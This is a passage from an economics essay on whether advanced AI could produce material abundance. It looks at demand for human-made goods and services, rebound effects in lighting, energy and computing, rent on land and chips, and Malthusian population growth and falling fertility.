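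Time limits what people can consume, and Trammell thinks this will reduce demand for human services. In a variant of his model, an hour with a human performer is worth 1 and an hour of machine-made entertainment is worth N(1 − e^−K), where N is the quality of what machines offer. Once the machine-made hour is worth more than 1, people stop going to see the performer even if the ticket is free. He compares this with films he would pay not to watch because they would take up an evening. The time limit also supports the case for satiation, since no one can watch two films at once or eat six dinners. After some point, machines can add to people's wellbeing only by offering something better.

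Machines may well keep offering something better. Trammell's main objection to his own model is that people keep inventing new goods. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 arguing that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and that nearly all spending would eventually go to singers, since a song would still take a singer. A thousand years later, almost no spending goes to singers, because people found new things to buy. At some point, anyone would prefer a first car or phone to another doubling of their horses.

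In the model, new goods raise the ceiling on the wellbeing that machine-made goods can provide. Let N now stand for that ceiling:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^−L)

When K and N are both 10 and L is 1, human services take 9 percent of spending. Suppose machine-made goods, K, then increase tenfold to 100. If nobody has invented anything, N is still 10 and human services take 99 percent of spending. If inventions have raised N to 100 as well, human services take 1 percent. People in the second case are about nine times better off than at the start, but one more unit of machine-made goods is worth exactly as much to them as before. Their wants have grown as fast as their means, so they have made no progress by the abundance condition.

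That result also shows a weakness in the condition. A Mongolian herder with plenty of horses may have been closer to having everything he wanted than a modern driver is, but few people would trade places with him. Wants that grow because something better has become available are a different problem from hunger, and from an arms race, which leaves people no better off.

### What richer people buy

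Alex Imas, who teaches at the University of Chicago and works on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about the demand for people. In *What will be scarce?*, he expects spending to move toward what he calls the relational sector, the goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement. This includes the work of artists and performers, but also of nurses, teachers, therapists and waiters. Even if AI did a doctor's paperwork and found the diagnosis, patients might still pay for a person to explain it to them. Imas opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

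Imas starts from the history of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. A 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

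Household budgets show the same tendency. In a 2022 US government survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. But education is Hirsch's example of a positional good, and parents who pay for an expensive school may be buying their child a place ahead of other children as much as a teacher's attention.

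Imas thinks competition of this kind is one reason why demand for human work will last. People want things more when others want them and can't have them, and that desire is hard to satisfy. Imas and Madarász (2024), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this by auctioning a T-shirt made for the study. The experiment, described in Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies*, involved 274 people who had each just earned $15. In one group anyone could bid, in another the researchers barred some people at random, and in a third only people who had said they wanted the shirt could bid. Bids were highest in the group with random exclusion. Each auction offered a single shirt, so the shirt was equally scarce with or without exclusion. In the third group, the people left out hadn't wanted the shirt, so the winner couldn't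 enjoy having something they wanted and were denied. In a second experiment with 95 people, random exclusion doubled the median bid to $5.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then asked whether AI changes this effect. They had people bid real money for art prints, telling some that a person had made the print and others that an AI had. They also told some bidders that the print was the only copy and others that it was one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and of an AI-made one by 21 percent. Imas attributes the difference to people regarding anything an AI makes as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he made the stronger claim that the number of copies made no difference to the price of AI prints. That conflicts with the essay's figures, which are the more cautious ones to rely on.

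Even at 44 percent, the result covers only one kind of object and one kind of buyer. If people value a print because others can't have it, demand for artists may never run out, but no amount of output could give everyone what they want. Care and teaching are different, since a patient doesn't usually value a nurse's kindness more because other patients go without it.

Other research suggests that the preference for human work is real but often weak when people have to pay for it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people liked the same painting less when its label named an AI as the maker, even if they couldn't tell AI and human works apart. In a survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 73 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to spend any money. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people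 the beginning of a short story, labeled as written by a human or an AI, and measured how much money and effort they would give up to finish it. Readers rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but they were willing to pay just as much for it and spent as long reading it.

Comparison with AI art also seems to affect how much people value human art. In one set of experiments summarized by Columbia Business School, people valued human-made art more when they saw it beside AI art, but not when nothing mentioned AI. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online image marketplace, where buyers had real alternatives, before and after it began accepting labeled AI-made pictures. Sellers using AI joined, and many of the others left. Stock images may be the least favorable case for Imas, since buyers rarely care who made them.

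### Have people ever had enough?

Trammell replied to Imas in a comment on the essay that the rich have spent more than the poor on human services since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. If rising income were all that mattered, performers should take up a large share of spending by now, but their share is close to zero because people have spent the money on new goods instead. So a billionaire's purchases today may be a poor guide to what an ordinary person will buy after decades of invention, just as a medieval lord's would have been to a modern family's budget.

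Imas answers that the right category is care, education, hospitality and similar services, rather than performers. These services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He also thinks today's rich are a better guide than medieval lords, because they can choose from a huge range of machine-made goods and still tend to choose human service. His argument has some force, but many of those 50 million people have jobs because no machine can yet do the work. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say how many of their customers would insist on a person if a machine did it better.

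Both economists cite work by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labor-intensive goods. Rising incomes therefore shift spending toward human work. In the United States, however, new technology has more than offset this shift by creating new uses for capital, and labor's share of income across the economy has fallen.

The evidence is clear that people's wants for single goods have limits. People in rich countries eat about as much as they want, and much cheaper food wouldn't make them eat several times more. For consumption as a whole, nobody has found a ceiling. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers looked for one in 2013, comparing survey answers within and between countries. Reported life satisfaction kept rising with income, by about the same amount for each doubling, and showed no sign of leveling off among the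 rich. But this also means that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the last. Raising income from $10,000 to $20,000 adds about as much as raising it from $100,000 to $200,000, which takes ten times as much money.

These data cover incomes far below those in the boldest AI forecasts. Only the very rich have lived with such means, and their behavior fits Keynes's distinction rather well. They spend only a small part of what they own. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could turn a large part of his Meta stake into personal spending but leaves it invested in data centers. Such people seem to want no more houses or dinners but still want influence, achievement or rank.

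If ordinary people turn out to be similar, machines could probably satisfy nearly all wants that don't depend on what others have. Relative wants would remain, but they would threaten the surplus (the output left over after subsistence) mainly where competing to satisfy them uses up real resources. A bidding war over beach houses doesn't reduce the food supply, but an arms race between countries with self-reproducing factories could use up most of what those factories make.

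## Does cheaper production leave more resources free, or use more of them?

People can absorb extra output by using more of a familiar good once it becomes cheap, even if they want nothing new. If AI halves the labor, energy and materials needed per unit of a good, half of those resources become free for other uses as long as people keep buying the same amount. If they buy more than twice as much, the good takes up more resources than before and leaves less for everything else.

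### Why better engines burned more coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), which asked how long Britain's coal would last, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better furnaces and engines would increase coal use. Many people expected them to stretch the supply. Jevons called this "a confusion of ideas" and added, "The very contrary is the truth."

Jevons used the blast furnace to explain the paradox that now bears his name. If furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, the iron trade becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron falls, buyers want more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. Jevons thought that even if coal use did not rise within one trade, that trade's growth would stimulate others that also burned coal.

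The history of the steam engine seemed to support Jevons's argument. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that few people could afford to run it. In Jevons's words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Between 1769 and 1859 engineers raised the work an engine could do with a given amount of coal at least tenfold, and steam power spread through mines and factories. Britain's coal use grew more than eightfold in the first six decades or so of the nineteenth century, while its population only doubled. It is unclear from these figures how much of the growth came from efficiency, since Britain was also building railways and selling its manufactures abroad.

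Jevons made an exception for home fires, which burned about a third of the coal. He thought that if families economized there, most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground. So the effect of saving coal depended on how much more people wanted of what the coal produced.

Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1 percent. Spending is price times quantity, so for small changes

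growth of spending = (elasticity − 1) × rate at which the price falls

When the price of a good falls, spending on it grows if the price elasticity of demand is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose a household uses 100 hours of lamplight a month and burns 100 units of fuel. New lamps need half as much fuel, so an hour of light costs half as much. If the household still used 100 hours, it would burn 50 units. If the elasticity is 1.5, it uses 283 hours and burns 141 units. If the elasticity is 0.5, it uses 141 hours and burns 71 units.

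The rebound effect is the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency. Economists express it as a share of the expected saving. In the second case the household expected to save 50 units and saved 29, so the rebound was about 41 percent. In the first case it was 183 percent. Economists call a rebound above 100 percent backfire, and Jevons expected it for industrial coal.

### Two centuries of cheaper light

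Lighting has the best long record, because people have always wanted roughly the same thing from it and historians can estimate how much light a candle, gas lamp or bulb gives. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, assembled prices and quantities for the United Kingdom over three centuries. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, which are in pounds at 2000 prices. A wax candle gives about 13 lumen-hours of light in an hour.

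| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Lumen-hours per person | Spending per person | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 0.5% |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 2.3% |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 2.0% |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 1.0% |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.2% |

In 1800 the average person used about as much light in a year as one wax candle gives in 85 hours. Over the next century the price of light fell 32-fold and use rose more than 200-fold, so spending per person increased sevenfold. In the twentieth century the price fell another hundredfold, but use rose only about fiftyfold. Spending halved, even though people became more than five times as rich.

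Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity of demand for light was about 1.2 until the 1840s, peaked at 1.7 in the 1860s, and fell below 1 around 1900. Since the First World War it has stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. They argue that early lamps gave only enough light for household chores, and that people found many new uses for light once gas and kerosene made it practical to work, study and socialize at night. After those activities became ordinary, more light added less benefit. The statistics are rough, and Fouquet and Pearson discarded some implausible results for the 1850s and 1860s, but the change of direction also appears in the raw prices and quantities.

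Tsao, Waide and Saunders (2008) drew a different conclusion from much of the same evidence in *The World's Appetite for Light*. They combined the British record with modern data from six continents and found that light use was proportional to GDP divided by the cost of light. That would put the elasticity at 1, so people would always spend the same share of income on light, about 0.7 percent by their formula. But the fit covers more than a hundred-thousandfold range in light use, so large departures from it look small. In their own data, British spending on light fell from about 2.1 percent of GDP in 1900 to 0.3 percent in 2000.

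The disagreement became practical when the LED, a far more efficient lamp, arrived. In 2010 Tsao and colleagues extrapolated the historical pattern to 2030 and found that light use could grow tenfold and the energy used for it could double. *The Economist* concluded that more efficient lighting could increase energy use.

So far, electricity use for lighting in U.S. homes and commercial buildings has fallen as LEDs have spread. These buildings used about 385 terawatt-hours for lighting in 2015, 60 percent of the national total of 641, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *A New DOE Study Characterizes the U.S. Lighting Market*. In 2020 they used 244 terawatt-hours, more than a third less, according to Lee, Donnelly and Phillips (2024) in *2020 U.S. Lighting Market Characterization*. Over those five years, LEDs rose from 8 percent of installed lamps to about 48 percent. Use in homes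 alone fell by nearly half, according to Electrical Contractor's *Lighting Revolution in Two Graphs*.

The fall in energy use for home lighting is uncertain because Lee and colleagues had no recent data on how long people leave their lights on at home, so they used hours from a 2012 study. If families responded to cheaper light by leaving more lamps on all evening, the estimate would miss it, but the error would have to be large to cancel the whole saving. Poorer countries may also differ. A study of rural Indian households in the 1990s, cited by Fouquet and Pearson, estimated the rebound for lighting at between 50 and 200 percent.

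### From one good to the whole economy

A study of a single good misses part of the rebound. Someone who buys a more efficient car may drive farther, and may also spend the savings on a flight, which uses fuel too. If many people buy such cars, the price of gasoline falls and other drivers use more. Firms that need less energy can also produce more cheaply, which makes the economy grow.

Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies that tried to include such effects. The average rebound was 58 percent in the 21 studies that simulated a whole economy in which prices and wages adjust, and 71 percent in the 12 that used historical data or other kinds of model. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the energy savings expected from efficiency.

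Estimates vary widely around the averages. When researchers varied the assumptions in their simulations, rebound ranged from around 12 percent to more than 200. One model gave over 100 percent for Scotland and a similar one about 30 percent for the whole United Kingdom, largely because Scotland exports so much electricity. Among studies based on other methods, Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to one that found a worldwide rebound of about 50 percent. They call another significant because it needed few assumptions, and it found that the United States lost the entire saving within four years. The evidence is good enough to rule out a negligible rebound, but not to establish whether the typical figure is nearer 50 percent or 100.

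A large rebound isn't necessarily bad for abundance. A government that wants to cut energy use will be disappointed, but the extra energy goes into goods and services that people want. The danger is that one use grows so fast that it takes resources from other uses that people need more.

Food shows how efficiency can free resources almost permanently. American farms shed most of their workers over the twentieth century because people could eat only so much of the cheaper food. Worldwide, cereal yields have doubled since 1972, according to the newsletter Roots of Progress, while the land farmers use has grown by less than 10 percent. The world's population roughly doubled over the same period, so most of the additional grain fed additional people. Demand per person does rise with income, because richer people eat more meat and each calorie of meat takes several calories of feed. Even so,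 poor families spend a much larger share of their income on food than rich families do.

Even where rebound is strong, heavy use need not exhaust a resource. Jevons expected expensive coal to end Britain's industrial lead, and he was wrong because oil and gas replaced much of the coal. Copper miners now dig about 16 times as much rock for each ton of metal as they did in 1900, yet the price of copper has stayed mostly flat because they have become about 16 times as efficient. But supply usually takes years to adjust, and prices can rise steeply in the meantime.

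### AI and the demand for computing

For decades, computing followed the same pattern as lighting in the twentieth century. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, but Patel, citing Jones, notes that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Moore's law is usually described as computing power getting steadily cheaper. In the same conversation, Trammell offered a "pessimistic" reading, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so quickly.

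AI may have changed that. Patel says that an H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that AI companies use heavily, costs more to rent than it did three years ago. Old computer hardware normally loses value quickly, and the world now has better chips and far more of them. With a fixed demand curve, buyers would rent more computing power only at a lower price, so demand must have grown faster than supply. Patel attributes this to better AI models, which do more valuable work per hour on the same chip.

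The price of a piece of AI work can therefore fall while the price of computing rises. Suppose better software lets a chip do ten times as much work in an hour, and the chip's rent goes up by 20 percent. Each piece of work then costs 88 percent less than before. If customers ask for eight times as much work, the chips are idle for a fifth of the time and their owners have to cut the rent. If customers ask for thirty times as much, the world needs three times as many chips, along with the electricity and memory to run them.

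Electricity forecasts suggest that cheaper production will use more resources. Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and the International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that this would double to 1,000 by 2030 if governments keep to their stated policies. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the projected increase. If chips and software did five times as much work per unit of electricity by then, data centers would do ten times as much work with twice the electricity. A thousand terawatt-hours would still be about 3 percent of the world's electricity, so AI is far from crowding out other uses everywhere, though it can do so locally where new power lines take years to build.

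The crowding is clearer in memory chips. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the world's available memory capacity. In December 2026 it forecast that the average smartphone would cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and that phone and PC shipments would both drop by about 14 percent. It expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. People who can afford only a cheap phone are losing out to data centers, even though the AI output those data centers produce gets cheaper every year.

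Lighting followed the same pattern in the nineteenth century, when each fall in price opened up new uses. The pattern may not last. Companies are building data centers ahead of customer demand, so part of the present demand rests on expected future use, and memory makers can build more factories. But Patel suggests that people may never get enough computing. Imas calls the number of new uses "the ultimate question", and nobody has good data on it. Lighting took about a century to go from using more resources to leaving more free, and an observer in 1880 would have had little reason to expect that change.

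### When automation raises rents

If demand for machine-made goods levels off, people will have resources to spend on other things, and some will bid for things that nobody can make more of. Song's simple model of this connects the spending test for abundance to the rent on fixed goods.

The model economy has a stock of general resources, M, that can go to any use. Producers turn some of it into an automated good, using q units of resources for each unit they make. If they make X units, this takes qX. People consume the rest of the resources directly, as ordinary goods, and Z is the total of those. There is also a fixed amount of land, S, with a rent of p per unit. Land stands for anything in fixed supply. The key assumption is that people always spend k times as much on land as on ordinary goods, where k is a constant that reflects their tastes. Two lines then give the result:

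p × S = k × Z

Z = M − qX

The first line is the assumption about tastes, and the second says that resources which do not go into the automated good end up as ordinary goods. Together they give

p × S = k × (M − qX)

The total rent on land is proportional to the resources left after making the automated good. Paying this rent uses up no resources, as with the bidding for sea-view houses.

Suppose M is 100, k is one half, and producers make 60 units of the automated good, each using 1 unit of resources. This leaves 40 units of resources, so the total rent is 20. Automation then halves the resources needed for each unit of the good to 0.5. The table shows how rent changes for three different responses by buyers.

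| Units people now buy | Resources used | Resources left | Total land rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| 120 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 150 | 75 | 25 | 12.5 |

Automation raises land rent when buyers increase their purchases less than in proportion to the fall in cost, because they then have more left to spend on everything else, including land. It lowers rent when they increase purchases more than in proportion. In the symmetrical version of the model, where everyone is alike, the outcome depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. Rents rise if having twice as much of it cuts the value of another unit by more than half, and fall if the value drops by less than that.

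Song ran the model with three values for how quickly that happens. As automation advanced, the rent on land rose by 7.1 units in one run, stayed the same in another, and fell by 3.7 in the third. The simulations use invented numbers, so they test the algebra rather than any real economy. Song suggests checking the theory by comparing land prices across cities with the resources their automated industries use.

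Song's spending test for abundance uses the same quantity, qX, the total spent on making a good. The good becomes fully abundant only if that total shrinks toward zero as its unit cost falls. Light in Britain was close to this point by 2000, when spending on it was 0.2 percent of income. It was not close in 1900, even though light cost a thirtieth of what it had in 1800. Total spending on AI is currently rising, but it is still early.

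In the model, total rent also can't exceed k × M, which is 50 in the example, however cheap the automated good gets. But this limit assumes that M stays fixed, which is the model's least realistic assumption for advanced AI. Labor is a large part of today's general resources, and AI that could replace it would increase M many times over. If M rose to 1,000 and the automated good took almost none of it, total rent would approach 500. People would have plenty of everything machines can make, but the price of a well-placed home would have risen about as fast as their incomes.

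The model also assumes that making the automated good requires no land, so an AI boom would pull spending away from land and lower its rent. Real data centers need sites and grid connections, so a strong rebound could instead raise the rent on those sites. The assumption that people spend a constant ratio on land and ordinary goods is also convenient but not well established. Song notes that several scarce goods that people need together could behave quite differently.

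### Will scarce computing capacity earn a lasting rent?

A fixed supply of computing capacity can stop earning rent, depending on what limits output. Suppose chips work together with other resources, people want 100 units of AI output and no more, and better technology makes every chip more productive. Producers need fewer and fewer other resources to make the 100 units, and competition pushes down the price of the output. In Song's simulation, chip owners receive a constant 35 percent of revenue, so their rent falls with the price, from 64 units to almost nothing, even though the number of chips stays the same.

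If the chips can instead produce only 100 units however good the rest of the technology gets, while people would buy 300 at the cost of production, the price rises until people want only 100. The chip owners keep the difference between price and cost. Cheaper production then widens that difference without lowering the price for buyers. In this simulation, the rent on chips rises from 446 units to 607 as automation advances.

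The high rents on H100s and the shortage of memory look more like the second case, at least for now. But better software lets each chip do more work, and companies can build more chips, so the limit can rise. Rents on computing would last only if demand for AI kept growing at least as fast as the amount of work all the world's chips can do. In the self-reproducing economy that Binder describes, factories would make chips along with everything else, so a chip shortage would probably end quickly. The factories could not make more land near a city, so owners of that land could go on collecting rent after chip owners no longer could.

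## Would human population growth use up the surplus?

Even if each person's wants stop growing, population growth can end abundance by dividing output among more people. Each additional person uses up part of the surplus unless that person also adds to output. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that population growth tends to use up the whole surplus. His theory fits much of the evidence from before the Industrial Revolution but fits the last hundred years very badly.

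### Why a better plow did not make farmers richer

In Malthus's account, when people earn more, they marry earlier and have more children, and fewer of them die young. But the amount of land is fixed, so as the population grows, each worker has less land to farm, produces less and earns less.

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, express the effect of population on income as an equation for the real wage, meaning the goods that a day's pay can buy:

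W = (1 − α) × A × (Z / L)^α

W is the real wage, A is productivity, Z is the amount of land and L is the number of workers. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly crowding lowers the wage. If α is one half, quadrupling the number of workers on the same land halves the wage.

Take a country where α is one half and the wage is 1, just enough for births to equal deaths. A better plow doubles productivity, and the wage rises to 2. Births now exceed deaths, and each additional worker lowers the wage a little. The population stops growing when the wage is back at 1, and by then it has quadrupled. The country grows four times as much food, but its workers are as poor as before. Landowners collect half the harvest as rent, so their income also quadruples.

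A plague has the opposite effect. If it kills three-quarters of the people, the survivors' wage doubles and stays above its old level until the population recovers. In this model, technology determines the size of the population in the long run, but living standards depend only on the balance of births and deaths. Subsistence income in this sense can be above the hunger level, because births equal deaths at a higher income where couples marry late and have few children.

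### English wages after the Black Death

England has unusually good records for testing this. Bouscasse and colleagues use the economic historian Gregory Clark's data on the wages of unskilled building workers, and population estimates that rely on village and manor records for the years before 1540. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues, including the Black Death of 1348, halved the population, and real wages rose substantially. Over the next 150 years the population recovered and wages fell. In 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If technology had improved much in the meantime, the same number of people on the same land would have earned more, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew about 2 percent per decade until 1800.

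Clark's own estimates of productivity fluctuate and are no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. But that dispute is over when growth began. The raw data show that before 1600, wages tended to rise when population fell and fall when it rose. The size of the gain to workers is less certain. Daily wages rose by about 160 percent between 1270 and 1440, but people also seem to have worked fewer days after the plague, and one estimate is that their yearly income rose by only about 70 percent.

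The return to low wages was very slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, England needed more than a century to regain half of the people it had lost. Two earlier studies put this time at 107 and 431 years. Tuscany did not return to its 1350 population until 1850, according to a commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online list of ways humanity might avoid subsistence.

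Because population responds so slowly to income, wages can stay above subsistence for as long as technology keeps improving. In the equation, the wage holds steady when productivity grows at α times the rate of population growth. Suppose α is one half, productivity grows 2 percent per decade, and each doubling of income adds 6 points to population growth per decade. Wages then settle about 60 percent above subsistence, where the population grows 4 percent per decade and cancels the improvement. If productivity grows 5 percent per decade and α falls to a quarter, because coal-burning steam engines reduce the need for land to grow fuel and feed horses, wages settle at about ten times subsistence. So a Malthusian economy that grows steadily can be rich, but if the growth stops, its people become poor again over several generations.

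The historian Bret Devereaux objects to the common use of Malthus to argue that no ancient government or invention could have made ordinary people better off. In ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), he accepts the logic but doubts that it had time to take effect, because populations grew so slowly that an invasion, a plague or a new technique usually arrived before they reached the Malthusian limit. He adds that crowding only partly explains the great plagues, since trade routes and unfamiliar diseases mattered more than hunger.

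Devereaux also argues that two societies can eat equally well but have very different living standards. A Roman town dweller who ate 3,000 calories a day and had a tiled roof, good pottery and clean water from an aqueduct was better off than a villager who ate the same amount but had a thatched hut and no pottery. Population growth pushes income down only to the point where births equal deaths, and goods with little effect on either can still become cheaper. This is a good objection to the claim that nothing improved before 1800. It is less reassuring about food, because people who live at the limit of their land have little to spare in a bad year.

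### Richer societies with fewer children

From the nineteenth century onward, the link between income and births reversed, in a process demographers call the demographic transition. Death rates fall first while parents keep having as many children as before, so the population grows very fast. Malthus wrote near the beginning of that stage in Britain. Later, births fall too, and growth slows and eventually stops. Almost every society that has become richer and better educated has gone through this transition.

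Demographers measure fertility as the number of children an average woman would have over her life at current birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself where few children die. World fertility has fallen from 5.3 in 1963 to about 2.2, according to James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*. In the United States it is 1.6, a record low, as Chamie (2026) reports in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*. More than two-thirds of humanity live in countries below replacement, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*

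The United Nations expects world fertility to fall below replacement around 2050. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this has probably happened already, in 2026. Their model, described in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), covers 236 countries and territories since 1950. The underlying trend is downward in 219 of them, and none is leveling off. The recent fall has been concentrated in poorer countries and among poorer and less educated women, whose large families had kept the world total up. Nobody can say exactly when fertility fell below replacement, because many poor countries count births badly. Fernández-Villaverde earlier put the date at 2023 in an interview with Derek Thompson, *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

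Population keeps growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the 2080s. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's model gives a peak of 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026). These forecasts imply an increase of between a tenth and a quarter from today's 8.2 billion. Ordinary economic growth of 2 percent a year would more than quadruple output by 2100, so on either forecast population growth would use up very little of what even a modest AI boom produced.

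After the peak, the population could fall quickly. At a fertility of 1.6, each generation is about three-quarters the size of the one before, so after four generations about a third of the original number remain. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see no economic force that pushes fertility back to 2.1. They guess that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. If they are right, the Malthusian pull toward subsistence has vanished, and the remaining question is whether it could return.

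### Fewer people, fewer ideas

A shrinking population could threaten growth for a different reason. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022), Charles Jones, the economist who also wrote about weak links, starts from the standard view that people find the new ideas that raise living standards. If a constant number of people produces ideas at a constant percentage rate, income per person grows forever. If the number of people shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so does the growth rate of ideas, and income per person climbs toward a ceiling:

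final income = today's income × e^(g / n)

Here g is today's growth rate of income per person and n is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1 percent, income per person levels off at about 2.7 times today's level. When Jones allows for ideas becoming harder to find, the ceiling drops to between 60 and 90 percent above today's income. He calls this outcome the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population slowly disappears. In the alternative, which he calls an Expanding Cosmos, population and income per person both keep growing. In his model, a society that waits too long to raise its fertility can remain on the Empty Planet path even if it later adopts the best possible policy.

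Income per person never falls in the Empty Planet scenario, so the people still alive would keep whatever abundance they had. The scenario also assumes that people are the only source of ideas. If AI can do research, the number of researchers depends on the number of computers. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that research effort must grow about 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 1 percent. A shrinking population could not sustain that growth in research for long, but an economy that builds its own data centers might do so easily.

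The same machines would change how an additional person affects everyone else's income. In Malthus's world, additional people also worked. When α is one half, doubling the population raises output by 41 percent, so output per head falls by only 29 percent. If machines do all the work, doubling the population adds almost nothing to output beyond some human services, and output per head falls by nearly half. New people would no longer be needed to produce ideas either. Most people in economic history supported themselves by working, so the historical record probably understates how much of the surplus each additional person would use up after full automation.

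### Whether low fertility can last

Robin Hanson expects low fertility to be temporary. In his Overcoming Bias post *This is the Dream Time*, he argues that income per person has risen only because output has grown faster than population, and that output can't keep doubling forever in a galaxy with a limited number of atoms. Some groups, such as Hutterites, Hmong and Mormons, already grow much faster than the people around them. Unless strong central controls prevent it, he expects such groups to eventually grow faster than the economy and push income per person down to near subsistence.

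The economist Bryan Caplan agreed with this for flesh-and-blood people, with qualifications. In a 2009 reply on Econlib, he noted that population and income have risen together so far, so the limit may be very far off. He also thought families could protect themselves by having few children and leaving them land and capital, which gain value as the population grows. Others would outnumber their descendants but not replace them. A reader replied that a poor majority would probably not let a rich minority keep so much, and Caplan's case seems weakest on this point. Caplan also pointed out that "subsistence" might include superb entertainment, art and science, since only the cost of raising a child would be high. Like Devereaux's pottery, these would improve the lives of people who still couldn't afford a third child.

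Hanson's argument depends on children resembling their parents in how many children they have, and there is evidence that they do. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) cites twin and family studies in which genes account for roughly 20 to 40 percent of the differences in how many children people have in modern societies. In one Danish generation, the 8.8 percent of people who had four or more siblings produced 15.1 percent of the births.

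Their model rests on a simple fact about averages. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average woman has two children, but the average child comes from a family of 2.5, because three of the four children grew up in the larger family. Breeders of animals use the same idea to predict how a trait changes:

change per generation = heritability × (family size of the average child − children of the average woman)

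Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, so the gap in brackets is exactly one child at any level of fertility. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 0.3 children per 30-year generation. A country with a fertility of 1.6 would reach 1.9 after one generation and 2.2 after two, which is above replacement. They project world fertility of 2.21 at the end of this century and a population of 12.4 billion in 2100, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion under the standard method.

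The forecast has done badly so far. By this arithmetic, American fertility should rise by about 0.05 every five years, but it has fallen from 1.8 in the UN's 2019 figures to 1.6. World fertility has already dropped to the level the model gives for 2100. Collins and Page did warn that new ways of living could delay the recovery, and they listed robotics, AI and absorbing virtual reality among the possible causes. Selection may be pushing fertility up while something stronger pushes it down, in which case we can't predict from heritability alone when fertility will recover.

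Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that it need not come at all. They divide women into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type, and count only daughters. If no one joins the high-fertility group from outside, it shrinks whenever

share of daughters who stay × daughters per woman < 1

If each woman in a high-fertility group has 1.2 daughters and 80 percent of them keep their mothers' habits, that leaves 0.96 such daughters per woman, and without newcomers the group slowly dies out. Arenberg and colleagues also give an example with newcomers, in which low-fertility women have only 0.33 daughters each and a quarter of those daughters switch to the high-fertility type. The whole population still shrinks by a little over 1 percent per generation, even though daughters of large families always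 tend to have large families.

How much this weakens Hanson's argument depends on family size. The table gives the share of its children a group must keep to grow, assuming that replacement takes 2.1 children per woman and no one joins from outside.

| Children per woman in the group | Share of children who must keep the group's habits |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 84% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 30% |

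Jones cites a study from 2000 that suggested ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel had more than seven children per woman. A group with that fertility rate could lose two-thirds of its children to the outside world and still grow. So although Arenberg and colleagues refute the claim that inherited fertility guarantees population growth, they acknowledge that they can't rule out one determined group eventually producing it.

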